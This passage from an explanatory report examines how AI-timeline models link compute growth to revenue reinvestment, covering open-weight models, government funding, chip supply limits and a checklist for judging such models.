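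Using more chips internally lowers the revenue yield but speeds up research. With the central values, a dollar of compute earns 40 cents a year, of which 20 cents goes on running costs and 15 cents replaces worn-out chips, so compute grows by about 5% a year. If half the chips serve customers and the lab moves a fifth of those to research, revenue falls to 32 cents while running costs stay the same, so compute shrinks by about 3% a year. Effective compute still grows as fast as before if algorithms become 3.25 times as efficient each year instead of three times.

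Patel expects labs to keep moving compute from customers to research, and thinks this had already begun by the summer of 2026. This shift lowers a lab's revenue per chip, which a forecaster might mistake for weak demand. The forecaster can distinguish the two by checking revenue per serving chip, which should not fall if the lab has only moved chips to research.

Models that a company has finished but not released can have the same effect. Patel said in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, partly for safety reasons. An unreleased model brings in no money, but it may help researchers if the company lets them use it. In the equations, this lengthens the use delay for revenue but not for research.

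Customers also take time to find uses for the models they already have, so revenue at any moment understates what existing capability can earn. Epoch AI thinks that if OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $300 billion and models stopped improving in August 2027, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry.

Many people get more from AI chatbots than they pay for. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked US adults how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplying the March average by 12 months and 115 million users gives $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion.

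Adding this to AI revenue would be a mistake. Half the users asked for no more than $11.40 a month, so a fairly small group accounts for most of the total. If a company charged everyone $11.40 a month, and people would pay as much as they had asked for, about half would stay and the company would earn $8 billion a year. The compute for free users costs money, and free use helps the reinvestment loop only when those users later become customers, look at advertisements or supply useful data.

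Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, widen the gap between value and revenue. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Patel says anyone can rent chips, run one of these models and sell its output at a profit. Customers' payments count as AI revenue, but the company hosting the model doesn't need to spend any of that revenue on research, so the reinvestment share falls. A business that runs the model on its own chips pays no AI company. Closed labs also have to charge less for anything a free model can do.

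A modeller can write the revenue yield as r = φ·V, where V is the yearly value that a dollar of compute creates and φ is the share of it that AI companies receive. If V doubles while φ halves, each dollar of compute creates twice as much value but r stays the same, so the revenue rule gives the same result as before. If this is happening, the use of AI should grow much faster than payments for it, after allowing for cheaper chips.

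Open-weight developers also show that a lab can follow the frontier at low cost. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese labs have 100 to 200 megawatts of compute, compared with more than 5 gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2026. Low revenue at one of these labs is therefore a poor predictor of how capable its models will be. But if the leaders ran out of money, the followers might well slow down too, since they would have less to copy.

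### Governments that pay for strategic reasons

A government may fund AI because it fears that a rival will develop advanced AI first. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an AI-driven acceleration to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. This funding doesn't depend on sales, and a bad year for AI companies could even increase it.

When a government buys AI services, it is a customer, and its payments are AI revenue. When it pays for data centres, training runs or chip factories, the money is outside finance and works like the parent company's fixed yearly payment in the earlier example. With a payment of Z a year,

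K' = (s·c·r − d)·K + Z

Suppose an industry with $1 trillion of compute uses its own revenue to add $50 billion more each year. A government that added another $100 billion a year would triple the industry's growth at first. But if factories are already selling every chip they can make, the government only takes chips from other buyers, and its spending adds nothing to the world's compute until it pays for new factories.

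Private spending on AI is now so large that even a huge government programme might not increase the total much. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A new programme as big as those two would therefore add less than companies already invest. Government money would matter far more if private investors withdrew.

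A revenue rule can lead modelers to blame a shortage of money when the real constraint is a shortage of chips, as in China. Patel says China's chip industry receives more subsidies than those of all other countries combined. Yet Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. US export controls limit what they can buy, and subsidies take years to produce working factories. Patel expects Chinese chip production to rise sharply in 2028.

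Political opposition can also stop spending that companies could afford. Local opposition ended at least 20 US data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A model should treat such cancellations as a lower S, since higher sales wouldn't have prevented them.

### Checking a published model

These questions help to judge a timeline model that uses the revenue-reinvestment rule.

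- **Whose revenue is it?** The model should count each customer's dollar once and say which costs it subtracts.
- **Where does spending start?** A pure revenue rule has to start well below today's total.
- **Does the growth rate come from one lab?** If so, part of it reflects a rising share of the world's chips and can't continue for long.
- **What happens to compute if revenue suddenly doubles?** If purchases of compute double at once at the same price, the model has no limit on chip supply.
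- **How much does AI speed up research?** It is worth running the model with gains of 0%, 9% and nearly 15% per index point. If the date moves by many years, it depends more on software than on revenue.
- **Do experiments have to grow with the largest training runs?** A model that assumes they don't should also show the date if they do.
- **Does better AI research automatically raise sales?** It shouldn't, unless the model gives a reason why broad capabilities keep up with narrow ones.
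- **Is the share of value that AI companies receive fixed?** Halving it shows how much the date depends on prices staying high.
- **Could anyone keep paying without a profit?** The model should either include government money or say that it assumes there is none.
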